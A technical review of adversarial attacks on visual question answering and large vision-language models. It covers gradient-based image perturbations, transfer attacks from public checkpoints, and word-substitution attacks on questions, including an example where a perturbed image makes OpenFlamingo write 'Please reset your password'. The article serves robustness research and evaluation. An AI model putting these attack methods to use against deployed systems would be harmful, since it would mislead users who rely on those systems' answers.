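# Adversarial robustness of pre-trained and fine-tuned visual question answering systems

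## How visual question answering systems are pre-trained and fine-tuned

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version that researchers still work on, in which people can ask about any part of the picture, including the background, and the system has to produce its own answer. They were thinking of applications such as helping visually impaired people. They also noted that answers can be scored automatically, since many are only a few words long.

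A VQA system is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when somebody deliberately alters the image or the question to cause an error. The alterations are small, typically a shift of a few brightness levels per pixel or one word swapped for a near-synonym. Most developers build a VQA system by downloading a checkpoint (the released weights of a model that somebody else trained on a large collection of image-text pairs) and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on questions and answers. An attacker can download the same checkpoint and use it to prepare inputs that attack the private fine-tuned system. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation because earlier attacks mostly assumed access to the fine-tuned weights, which a real attacker may well lack.

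The models in this literature come in two designs. Fused models such as ViLT, ALBEF and OFA, mostly from 2020 to 2023, process the image and question together in one network. Large vision-language models (LVLMs), the current design, connect a vision encoder to a large language model that writes the answer. Fused models are now historical, but they still matter because much of the evidence on attacks through a public checkpoint comes from them.

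### From pixels and words to an answer

The simplest fused model is *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021). Its input could be a street photograph of 384 by 640 pixels and the question "What colour is the bus?"

ViLT cuts the photograph into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 12 × 20 = 240 patches. Each patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and a single matrix multiplication turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch token. A tokenizer splits the question into words and word pieces, and a lookup table supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each. The model adds two more vectors to each of these, one that encodes its position and one that marks it as image or text. The model also places an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence to collect a summary of the whole input.

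The sequence then passes through a transformer of twelve layers. In each layer an attention step gives every vector a weighted mixture of all the others, so the vector for "bus" can pick up content from the patches where the bus is. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer the model takes the class token $z^{12}_0$ and computes

$$p = \tanh\left(z^{12}_0\, W_{\text{pool}}\right),$$

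where $W_{\text{pool}}$ is a learned matrix. An answer head, which is a two-layer network with 1,536 hidden units, converts $p$ into 3,129 scores, one for each answer on a fixed list. The highest score decides, and here it should belong to "red". Treating VQA as a choice from a few thousand frequent answers was common practice for fused models, and it means that such a model can never give an answer outside the list.

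Every operation between the colour values and the answer scores is differentiable, so someone who has the model's weights can compute, for each colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the score for "red". Gradient attacks on images start from this calculation. Words can't be changed slightly in the same way, because a question either contains a given word or does not.

Models before ViLT mostly ran an object detector over the image first and passed on features of the detected regions. ViLT removed the detector, which cut the running time from roughly 900 milliseconds to 15 in Kim and colleagues' measurements. However, the best ViLT variant was less accurate, scoring 71.26 on the VQAv2 benchmark against 75.95 for the strongest detector-based model in their comparison. Kim and colleagues suspected that a detector helps because VQA questions are typically about objects.

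ALBEF (*Align before Fuse*; Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) also works without a detector but keeps the image and question separate for longer. A twelve-layer vision encoder processes the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while a six-layer text encoder processes the question. A six-layer multimodal encoder then combines them through cross-attention, which adds information from the image's vectors to the question's vectors at each layer. An attacker can therefore try to disturb the model's internal features in the vision encoder, whose output depends only on the image, or in the multimodal encoder, whose output also depends on the question.

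*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) distinguishes fused models of this kind from aligned models such as CLIP, which have separate image and text encoders but no component that combines them. CLIP compares one image vector with one text vector by a dot product. This works very well for finding the caption that fits a picture but badly for reasoning about the picture. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's features to decide whether a sentence describes a pair of photographs, it scored 50.99%, where guessing gives 50%. Many LVLMs nevertheless use CLIP's image encoder as their vision encoder.

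### Pre-training objectives

The web has many captions but few question-answer pairs, so pre-training uses tasks that need only an image and its accompanying text. ALBEF's smaller training set had 4.0 million images and 5.1 million image-text pairs, from two web collections and two curated ones. Three pre-training objectives recur across the fused models.

Masked language modelling hides some of the caption's words and trains the model to restore them from the remaining words and the image. Both ViLT and ALBEF select 15% of the tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted distribution over the vocabulary and the true token. Kim and colleagues give the example of "giraffe", which the tokenizer splits into three pieces. If only the middle piece is masked, the model can predict it from the other two without using the image, so ViLT masks whole words. Of the three objectives, this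 one is closest to VQA, since the word missing from "the bus is [blank]" is also the answer to "what colour is the bus?"

In image-text matching, the model predicts whether a text belongs to an image. ViLT creates mismatched pairs by replacing the image with a random one half of the time. These mismatches are usually easy to detect, so ALBEF samples hard negatives, which are texts from the same training batch that resemble the correct one but differ in detail.

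Contrastive alignment works on the separate encoders, before fusion. ALBEF maps the class token of the image and the class token of the text to vectors of 256 numbers and takes their dot product as the similarity $s(I,T)$. For an image $I$ and a stock of $M$ stored texts, the probability that the model assigns to text $m$ is

$$p_m(I)=\frac{\exp\left(s(I,T_m)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\left(s(I,T_k)/\tau\right)},$$

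with a learned temperature $\tau$. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true pairing, averaged with the same quantity computed from text to image. To see the size of the numbers, take three texts with similarities 0.8 (the true caption), 0.5 and 0.1, and $\tau = 0.1$. The true caption then gets a probability of about 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05. ALBEF does this with a stock of 65,536 stored representations instead of three.

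ALBEF's full objective is the unweighted sum of the three losses. Li and colleagues measured how much each addition improved the model's score after fine-tuning on VQA. With only masked words and matching, the score was 71.40. Contrastive alignment raised it to 73.29, hard negatives to 73.81, and momentum distillation to 74.54. This last technique trains the model partly on the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, which reduces the effect of captions that fit their images poorly. Enlarging the training set to 14 million images raised the score to 75.84.

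The other fused models vary this method. TCL, introduced in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (2022), extends the contrastive part of ALBEF's approach. In *VLMo*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each transformer block a shared attention layer and a pool of expert networks for the different modalities. They pre-trained the model in stages so that it could also learn from image-only and text-only data. *BLIP* (2022) handled noisy web data by removing poor captions and adding synthetic ones. Its objectives are contrastive alignment, matching and caption generation.

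### What fine-tuning changes

A pre-trained ViLT checkpoint can restore a hidden word and judge whether a caption fits an image, but it has no layer that outputs VQA answers, so fine-tuning adds one. Kim and colleagues attached the two-layer answer head described above and trained for ten epochs on VQAv2. *VLATTACK* assumes that such training updates all the weights, including the pre-trained ones. The developer's private model then shares the public checkpoint's layout and started from its weights, but the attacker no longer knows any of the private weights exactly. The attacker also has no answer head on which to compute a loss, but can instead use a feature-level loss, which rewards any change in the checkpoint's internal features and needs no answer labels.

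In *VLATTACK*, Yin and colleagues sort models into two classes by how they adapt to a task. Encoder-only models, such as ViLT, receive a new prediction layer for each task. Encoder-decoder models, such as UniTAB and OFA, generate their output one token at a time until an end token, so the same network can serve every task without structural change. *UniTAB* (2021) put words and bounding-box coordinates into a single output sequence. *OFA* (2022) has a similar structure, according to the appendix of *VLATTACK*, and differs mainly in training, which covers many tasks jointly, some with only one modality. An attacker who has the pre-trained checkpoint of an encoder-decoder model therefore has a version of every layer that the fine-tuned target will use.

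The label "encoder-only" fits some models loosely. *VLATTACK* lists ALBEF as encoder-only, but for VQA Li and colleagues gave it a six-layer decoder that generates the answer instead of a classification head. At test time, they restricted the decoder to 3,192 candidate answers for a fair comparison with classifiers. They initialised it from the pre-trained multimodal encoder, so even the part added for VQA started from public weights. Similarly, *VLATTACK* treats BLIP as an encoder with a task-specific head, while the BLIP paper describes a mixture of encoder and decoder that can work in either mode. How much of a fine-tuned model is unknown to an attacker therefore depends on details that the label doesn't specify, such as how the model produces answers and which weights it starts from.

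### Large vision-language models

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that BLIP's vision and language weights depend on each other so closely that switching to a new language model means retraining much of the system. BLIP's successor, BLIP-2, avoids this by freezing a pre-trained vision encoder and a pre-trained language model and training only an alignment module between them. This module converts the encoder's features into inputs that the language model can use.

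*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes for InstructBLIP, a related LVLM. The vision encoder turns the image into 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers each. The alignment module, a small transformer called the Q-Former, takes these vectors and the question as input and outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers. Another layer expands each of these to 4,096 numbers, the width the language model expects. The language model then receives them with the question text and writes the answer. The Q-Former reduces about 362,000 numbers to fewer than 25,000, which are the language model's only source of information about the image. Zhang and colleagues target this bottleneck in their attack.

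Systems differ in which parts stay frozen during training. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP train the Q-Former while keeping the vision encoder and language model frozen. Zhang and colleagues describe the prevailing practice more broadly, as training an alignment module while also fine-tuning the pre-trained parts. Developers can also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added or selected weights and freezes the rest. This choice directly affects security because a frozen vision encoder inside a private system has exactly the same weights as the copy anyone can download, whereas full fine-tuning moves the weights at least some distance from their public values.

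The table lists the models that appear repeatedly in the attack literature. The LVLMs in it are early ones, from 2023.

| Model | Structure | Pre-training | Attacked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | One transformer over patches and words; new answer head for VQA | Masked words, matching | *VLATTACK*; *VQAttack* |
| ALBEF | Vision, text and multimodal encoders; added answer decoder | Contrastive, masked words, matching | Zhang, Yi and Sang (not on VQA); *VQAttack* |
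| TCL | Three encoders, as in ALBEF | Extended contrastive part | Zhang, Yi and Sang (not on VQA); *VQAttack* |
| VLMo | Shared attention, modality experts | In stages, with single-modality data | *VQAttack* |
| BLIP | Vision encoder and multimodal encoder-decoder | Contrastive, matching, captioning | *VLATTACK* |
| UniTAB | Encoder-decoder, unchanged for VQA | Aligning words with boxes | *VLATTACK* |
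| OFA | Encoder-decoder, unchanged for VQA | Many tasks jointly | *VLATTACK* |
| BLIP-2, InstructBLIP | Vision encoder, Q-Former, language model | Q-Former trained between frozen parts | *QAVA* |

Yin, Ye and colleagues (2024) followed *VLATTACK* with *VQAttack*, in which they computed perturbations on one pre-trained model and tested them on VQA models of a different design.

### Datasets and the VQA score

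Agrawal and colleagues defined the VQA task and released the first dataset for it, with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Most later work uses the second version, VQAv2, from *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which aimed to give image understanding a larger role. The validation part of VQAv2, from which attack studies draw their test cases, contains 40,504 images and 214,354 questions. Ten human annotators answered each question. Zhang and colleagues report that the questions are unevenly distributed, with only three questions for more than 18,000 of these images and fifty or more for just 50 of them. The questions are short, averaging 6.21 words by Yin and colleagues' count, which leaves an attacker few words to change.

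TextVQA, from 2019, tests whether a model can read by asking about writing in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign. *VQAttack*, by Yin and colleagues, uses it alongside VQAv2 and scores answers on both datasets against ten reference answers.

Annotators disagree, so the standard accuracy measure gives partial credit. The VQA score of an answer $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of annotators who gave } a}{3}\right).$$

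Suppose six annotators call the bus "red", two call it "orange", one writes "maroon" and one "dark red". The answer "red" scores 1, "orange" scores 2/3, "maroon" scores 1/3 and "blue" scores 0. The official evaluation applies the formula to each of the ten possible groups of nine annotators and averages the results, which lowers "orange" to 0.6 and "maroon" to 0.3 and leaves "red" at 1. A model's overall score is the mean over all questions, usually given as a percentage. Yin and colleagues describe the score in their footnotes as the percentage of the ten reference answers that match the prediction, which, taken literally, would give "red" 60% instead of 100%.

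### Adversarial examples and the terms for measuring them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. For images the usual limit is a maximum change per colour value, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each one to move by at most four steps up or down. Given a target model $S$, an image $x$, a question $t$ and a set $Y$ of correct answers, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ with

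$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad S(x',t)\notin Y.$$

Questions need a different limit. In *VLATTACK*, Yin and colleagues change at most one word and use a separate sentence encoder to check that the similarity between the old and new question is at least 0.95.

The standard way to find $x'$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Its forerunner, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of a loss $L$ once and moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps:

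$$x^{(m+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{(m)}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L\left(x^{(m)},t\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which clips every colour value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so all colour values with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount. With the settings in *QAVA* (budget 8, step 2, twenty steps), a value that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. Four steps in one direction take it to the edge, and the clipping holds it there unless the gradient changes sign, as it may once the rest of the image has changed. The loss can be the error on the correct answer, if the attacker has an answer head, or a feature-level loss.

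Zhang, Yi and Sang allow a perturbation budget of 2/255, *QAVA* allows 8/255 and *VLATTACK* allows 16/255 for VQA. Their success rates are not directly comparable because the largest budget is eight times the smallest.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and researchers classify attacks by how many of them the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows all of the target's weights, in a grey-box attack some of them, and in a black-box attack none. An attack on an LVLM with a frozen public vision encoder can be grey-box, because the encoder's weights are available to anyone. Not all papers use these terms in the same way. In *VLATTACK*, Yin and colleagues call their setting black-box because the fine-tuned weights are secret, although the attacker has the checkpoint they were fine-tuned from and can query the target and see its answers.

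An attacker without the target's weights can compute the perturbation on a source model whose weights are accessible, then try it on the target. If it also misleads the target, the perturbation is said to transfer. The source may be the pre-trained checkpoint from which the target was fine-tuned, or a model of a different design.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the answer to one that counts as wrong. Researchers normally include only inputs that the target model answered correctly before the attack. *VLATTACK* uses 5,000 such samples from each dataset, and *VQAttack* uses 6,000 from VQAv2 and 1,000 from TextVQA that every target model answered correctly. When selecting these samples, both count a prediction as correct only if it matches the answer with the highest VQA score. After the attack, *VLATTACK* still treats that answer as the only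 correct one, so a change from "red" to "orange" in the bus example is a success. *VQAttack* compares the new answer with the whole set of correct answers, so the attack fails if "orange" is in the set.

An attack's success rate differs from the loss of accuracy it causes. For example, a model might answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, with each answer scored as right or wrong. An attack that turns 300 of the 750 correct answers into errors has a success rate of 40%. If the 250 answers that were already wrong stay wrong, accuracy falls from 75% to 45%, a loss of 30 percentage points. *QAVA* reports the VQA score that remains after the attack, while *VLATTACK* and *VQAttack* report success rates on VQA.

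## How attacking a VQA model differs from attacking an image classifier

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed set. Somebody who has its weights can attack it by searching for a nearby image $x'$ that gets a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, a label of the attacker's choice. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, set the targeted versions for classifiers and for VQA side by side. With $a$ for the chosen label or answer and $t$ for the question, they are

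$$\text{classifier: } f(x')=a,\quad d(x',x)\le B; \qquad \text{VQA: } f(x',t)=a,\quad d(x',x)\le B,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two images and $B$ is the largest distance allowed.

The only difference is the extra argument $t$. For a single fixed question, ViLT, which chooses from a list of 3,129 answers, is an image classifier with 3,129 classes, and PGD works on it unchanged. Attacks get more complicated when the question can vary or when the model writes its answer freely. The survey *Multimodal Research in Vision and Language* (Uppal, Bhagat and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction, treating VQA as classification when the model picks from a pool of answers and as generation when the answer is free-form.

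### Choosing the loss

A classifier's image has one correct label $y$, so an untargeted attack raises $-\log p(y\mid x')$. LVLMs write their answers one token at a time. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, therefore added up the loss over the $m$ tokens of a correct answer and searched for

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log p\left(y_l\mid y_{<l},\,t,\,x'\right).$$

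Suppose the correct answer is "dark red", and the model gives "dark" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "red" a probability of 0.9 after "dark". The loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. The second term is calculated as if the model had already written "dark", so raising it achieves nothing once the attack has made the model start with another word. The loss can also rise while the answer stays right, for instance when the model switches from "red" to "the bus is red".

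Having several correct answers causes a similar problem. In the earlier bus example, an attack that only lowers the probability of "red" may change the answer to "orange", which still earns a VQA score of 0.6. Schlarmann and Hein sampled one correct answer per question and attacked that. On VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind people, they avoided sampling "unanswerable" unless more than half of the ten annotators had chosen it, because annotators often wrote "unanswerable" for questions that others answered accurately.

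*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a later, stronger attack that worked through the five most frequent of the ten reference answers, dropping each sample as soon as its score reached zero. It also included targeted attacks towards the strings "Maybe" and "Word", presumably because these are rarely correct answers. On 200 VQAv2 samples at a budget of 2/255, this left the LVLM OpenFlamingo with a score of 4.6, against 6.9 for the single-answer attack. Runs averaged 40 minutes instead of about five hours, because the slow high-precision steps ran only on samples that had survived the faster ones.

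These attacks change only the image. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so attacks on the question search among substitutes. The attacker may also control only one of the two inputs. Schlarmann and Hein considered a third party who publishes an altered image that an honest user later shows to the model. Such an attacker often won't know what the user will ask.

### One image, three questions

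This example uses the photograph of the red bus again, now with three questions. For each question, the margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, so the model is right when the margin is positive. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the photograph has only four colour values and that the margins depend on them linearly.

| Question | Correct answer | Margin before | Effect on the margin of raising each value by one level | Margin after |
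|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bus? | red | 2.0 | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | −1.2 |
| How many people are waiting? | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Is it raining? | no | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.6 |

An attacker who can change each value by up to four levels targets the colour question and lowers its margin as far as possible with changes of −4, +4, −4 and −4. The colour margin falls by 4 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 3.2, and the model no longer answers "red". The same changes raise the margin of the counting question by 0.8 and lower that of the rain question by only 0.4, so the model still answers both correctly. Neither of these answers is especially robust, though. A perturbation aimed at the rain question would lower its margin by 2.0, which is enough to make the model answer it incorrectly.

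In a real model, an attack on one question does more damage to the answers to other questions when the questions' gradients point in similar directions. I expect the gradients to be more similar for questions about the same object than for unrelated questions, and also when the perturbation corrupts features that the model computes before it processes the question, such as those from ALBEF's vision encoder. Attacks designed without knowing the question rely on these shared features.

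An attack on a classifier succeeds or fails on an image, whereas an attack on a VQA model succeeds or fails on an image and a question together. The validation images in VQAv2 have more than five questions each on average, so a 90% success rate on attacked pairs doesn't measure how many other questions about the same image the model would still answer correctly. The success rate that Xu and colleagues use, for instance, counts only the attacked question.

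### Guessing and the language prior

An attack that only destroys visual information does limited damage on yes/no questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. If the perturbation makes the image useless, the model will still get about 50 right by guessing. The same perturbation could leave very few correct answers among 100 questions about colours or brand names. To reduce the yes/no score below 50, the attacker has to push each answer to its opposite. With only two possible answers, an untargeted attack is therefore the same as a targeted one. Accuracy under attack thus depends partly on the mix of questions in the test set.

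VQA models learn which answers usually go with which questions and use this to guess, a tendency researchers call the language prior. It mattered a great deal when Xu and colleagues attacked two VQA systems that predate pre-trained transformers. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, used one network for all questions, while N2NMN assembled a different network for each question out of modules. Both computed an attention map, which weights the image regions by their relevance to the question. One aim of the study was to find out whether this localisation makes attacks harder.

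Their attack minimised a sum of three terms:

$$L(x',t,a)+\lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a\neq a]\,\bigl(\tau-L(x',t,\hat a)\bigr)+\lambda_2\,\text{ReLU}\bigl(d(x',x)-B+\kappa\bigr).$$

$L(x',t,a)$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target answer $a$, and $\hat a$ is the model's current answer. The first term makes the target answer more likely. The second makes the current answer less likely while it differs from the target, and the constant $\tau$ keeps this term from going negative. The third replaces PGD's clipping. It is zero until the distance comes within a small $\kappa$ of the limit $B$, and then grows. The search started from random noise around the source image and ran for at least 50 steps, stopping once the model gave the target answer. $B$ was a root-mean-square change of 20 brightness levels, looser than the maximum changes of 1 to 16 levels common in later work.

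The attack succeeded against both models on all 100 hand-picked combinations of image, question and plausible wrong answer, although both had answered correctly on the original images. It also succeeded on 94% to 96% of 30,000 combinations made by matching each of five images with 6,000 question-answer pairs. These pairs were random, so some of the successes may be cases where the model would have given the target answer anyway. The attention maps offered little protection. In one example, both models had attended to a stop sign when answering, but the altered image shifted their attention to a street sign and made them report a one-way sign.

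The starting image hardly affected whether an attack succeeded. In a test with ten question-answer pairs and 5,000 images, attacks succeeded on every image for nine pairs and on none for the tenth. On N2NMN, the failing pair was the question "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target answer "japan".

Xu and colleagues then chose targets of the wrong type for the question, such as a number for a question about colour. The success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. In one example, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target was "partly". The altered image spread MCB's probability across so many answers that the top one, "yes", had only 4.2%, but the attack still couldn't make the model answer "partly". By contrast, earlier work on image classifiers had found that targeted attacks could make a classifier give any label to any image.

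This offers little protection against an attacker who just wants a wrong answer, because most questions have many wrong answers of the right type. It may not hold for LVLMs either. Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo caption ordinary photographs with "Please reset your password" in 52% of cases at a budget of 1/255 and in all cases at 4/255. However, their prompt asked for a caption, so the test doesn't directly show what would happen with a question that strongly suggests a type of answer.

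The language prior can also make a model look robust when it is barely using the image, since a model that ignored the image entirely would be immune to every image attack. Xu and colleagues found that N2NMN gave fewer distinct answers than MCB and tended to choose ones that suited the question regardless of the image. They suggest this made it harder to raise N2NMN's confidence in some targets.

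### OpenFlamingo at one brightness level

Schlarmann and Hein applied the token-by-token loss to the 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo, which connects a CLIP vision encoder to a language model through added cross-attention layers. With access to all the weights, they ran 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, on 1,000 samples from each dataset. When each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, accuracy fell from 34.72% to 1.92% on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and from 17.94% to 3.05% on VizWiz. Raising the limit to 4/255 lowered the scores only slightly further, to 1.14% and 2.06%.

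Putting four solved examples in the prompt didn't help. The model's accuracy on OK-VQA still fell from 32.92% to 1.86% with a perturbation budget of 1/255, whether the attacker changed all the images or only the one the question was about.

They also measured how the number of attack steps affects the result, using 100 images and a captioning task at 1/255. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. The score was 73.88 after one step, which would have made the model look fairly robust, but it fell to 38.57 after ten steps, 19.39 after a hundred and 7.49 after 5,000.

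Schlarmann and colleagues later ran their stronger attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an LVLM that connects CLIP's vision encoder to a language model through a simple projection. The attack lowered the model's VQAv2 score from 74.5 to 2.9 at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.0 at 4/255.

### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision

These figures are hard to reconcile with a more recent test. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, an LVLM that adds cross-attention layers to an 8-billion-parameter language model. They drew 500 samples from the VQAv2 validation set and ran untargeted PGD with full access to the weights, keeping the question fixed. They used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 255/255 and between 5 and 30 steps. On clean images,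 LLaVA scored 87.4% and Llama 42.8%.

The table gives their results at five of the six budgets. The columns for the share of clean accuracy lost are calculated from their figures.

| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Points lost | Share lost | Llama accuracy | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 8% | 36.2% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 10% | 33.0% | 9.8 | 23% |
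| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 12% | 36.2% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 23% | 37.4% | 5.4 | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 41% | 31.4% | 10.2 | 25% |

Llama's largest loss was 10.4 points, at 4/255. Its clean accuracy in the last run was 41.6% because the researchers had to repeat that run on a new random sample after an interruption. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more robust of the two in this setup, particularly at large budgets. They suggest this may be due to its cross-attention layers and its much larger training set of billions of image-text pairs.

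The lower starting point probably explains part of the result. Llama started at 42.8%, so it couldn't lose more than 42.8 points, while LLaVA could lose twice as many. As a share of clean accuracy, Llama lost more than LLaVA at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and less only at the two largest budgets, where the changes to the image are easy to see. Llama also lost more points at 8/255, but the margin of error is three to four points, so a difference this small is unreliable.

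Guessing would strengthen the effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that either model could answer 30% of these questions correctly without seeing the image. About 57 points of LLaVA's accuracy and 13 points of Llama's would then depend on the image, and an attack that only destroys visual information could remove no more than that. Llama's loss of 10.4 points would be about 80% of its maximum, and LLaVA's loss of 36 points about 63%. Fox and colleagues don't report scores for a blank image, which would have shown how accurate the models are without visual information.

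Llama's accuracy before the attack was well below the 75.2% that Meta reports for it on VQAv2. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own implementation, such as the prompt format or the image preprocessing. They argue that this matters little because they compare changes in accuracy, but I don't find that convincing. If a faulty setup made Llama miss questions it could otherwise answer, those questions could no longer count as losses under attack, and the ones it still answered correctly may well be the easiest or the most guessable. Fixing the setup, or testing only questions that both models had answered correctly, would have given a fairer comparison.

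A bigger problem is that the attack was weak. At 2/255, LLaVA's larger version still scored 80.4% under it, while the smaller version scored 2.9% under the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two versions share a vision encoder and Schlarmann and colleagues measured nearly the same clean score for both (75.5% and 74.5%). Fox and colleagues took only five steps of half a brightness level at this budget. Their published update rule also includes the image and the question but not the correct answer, so it is unclear whether they used the loss that an attacker on VQA would want to raise.

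The Llama results support the same conclusion. Every perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 128/255, so the best attack at the larger budget must do at least as much damage to the same samples. Yet Llama lost 10.4 points at the smaller budget and only 5.4 at the larger. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the photograph with any image, and LLaVA still scored 51.4%. These results suggest that the search failed to find the most damaging images, and that lenient scoring and guessing kept the scores up.

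Fox and colleagues scored answers leniently, giving full credit if an answer matched any one annotator's or if either text contained the other. This probably accounts for much of the gap between their clean score for LLaVA, 87.4%, and the 75.5% that Schlarmann and colleagues measured for the same version. The rule can also hide damage from an attack. Taken literally, it accepts "not sure" when an annotator wrote "no", because "not sure" contains "no".

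The study shows that even a weak attack somewhat reduces both models' accuracy, but it doesn't establish which model is more robust. If Llama's design does offer some protection, cross-attention alone can't be the reason. OpenFlamingo also feeds image features to its language model through cross-attention layers, and its VQAv2 score fell from 48.5 to 1.8 at 2/255 under the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues.

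## Changing the question, alone and together with the image

An attacker can't change a question in small steps the way they can change a colour value. With the model's weights, they can still compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a word piece's vector, but the lookup table contains only one vector per word piece, and almost all the points between those vectors don't correspond to any word piece.

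Suppose word vectors had two numbers instead of 768, with "colour" at (1.0, 0.2) and its nearest neighbour, "shade", at (0.6, 0.8). A small gradient step might move "colour" to (1.0, 0.3). The attacker has to submit text, so they must round the new point to the nearest word, which is still "colour". Reaching "shade" takes a step about seven times as long in a different direction, and the gradient only describes the loss close to the starting point. Attackers therefore try real substitute words and keep the ones that work. With 50 candidates for each position, a six-word question has 300 variants that differ in one word, but about 18 billion if every word may change.

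### How BERT-Attack chooses a word

The usual tool for this search is BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which takes substitute words from BERT, a text-only transformer trained to restore hidden words. The attack needs the target model's output scores but not its weights.

It first ranks the words by importance. For a sentence $S$ with correct answer $y$, the importance of word $i$ is

$$I_i = o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\setminus i}),$$

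where $o_y$ is the score of the correct answer and $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with word $i$ masked. For "What colour is the bus?", masking "colour" might lower the score of "red" by 3.8, masking "bus" by 1.9 and masking any other word by less than 0.5. The attack would then start with "colour".

BERT then generates substitutes by predicting, from the whole sentence, the most probable words for every position in a single pass. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. They discard function words and, for sentiment tasks, use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, which BERT's predictions don't separate from synonyms.

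The attack then submits each candidate to the target model and stops as soon as the answer changes. If no candidate changes the answer, the attack keeps the one that lowers the correct answer's score most and moves on to the next word. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, this procedure reduced accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 20.2% when the attack took the words in random order.

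The last check is a sentence-similarity threshold. A separate encoder turns the original and altered sentences into vectors, and the researchers discard finished examples if the two vectors are not similar enough. BERT-Attack does not use this threshold during its search.

### Whether the question still means the same

Each substitution in this invented example changes the model's answer from "red" to something else.

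| Changed question | New answer | Is the new answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| What shade is the bus? | dark red | Hardly; the wording invites a more exact answer |
| What size is the bus? | large | No; this is a different question |
| What colour is the van? | white | No, if there is a white van in the picture |
| What colour is the coach? | blue | Yes, if "coach" clearly refers to the bus |

If the evaluation still uses "red" as the correct answer, all four count as successful attacks, although only the last is a clear error by the model. VQA questions are especially prone to this problem because they average about six words, and a single word often determines what the question is about. A similarity threshold removes some bad substitutes, but the encoder measures how similar two sentences are in general meaning, not whether they have the same answer for a particular image.

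Short texts were harder for BERT-Attack in Li and colleagues' own tests. On film reviews averaging 215 words, it changed 4.4% of the words, and the average similarity to the original was 0.86. On sentences averaging eight words, it changed 12.4%, or about one word each, and the average similarity was only 0.40, far below the minimum of 0.95 in *VLATTACK*. Li and colleagues expected substitutes chosen from context to be less reasonable in very short texts, and suggested adding synonym lists.

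They also asked three people to label original and altered texts. On MNLI, the majority label was correct for 90% of the originals but only 70% of the altered texts, so some substitutions had probably changed the right answer or made it unclear. The target model's accuracy fell much further, from 85.1% to between 7.9% and 11.9%. Changes in meaning therefore can't explain most of the drop on that task, but they could explain more of it on VQA, where the texts are shorter. To check this for VQA, people could answer each changed question about the same image.

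### Attacks on systems that explain their answers

Some VQA systems write a short explanation along with the answer. In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied BERT-Attack to such systems, built on a small language model that receives image features from CLIP. They accepted a changed question if its similarity to the original was at least 0.8.

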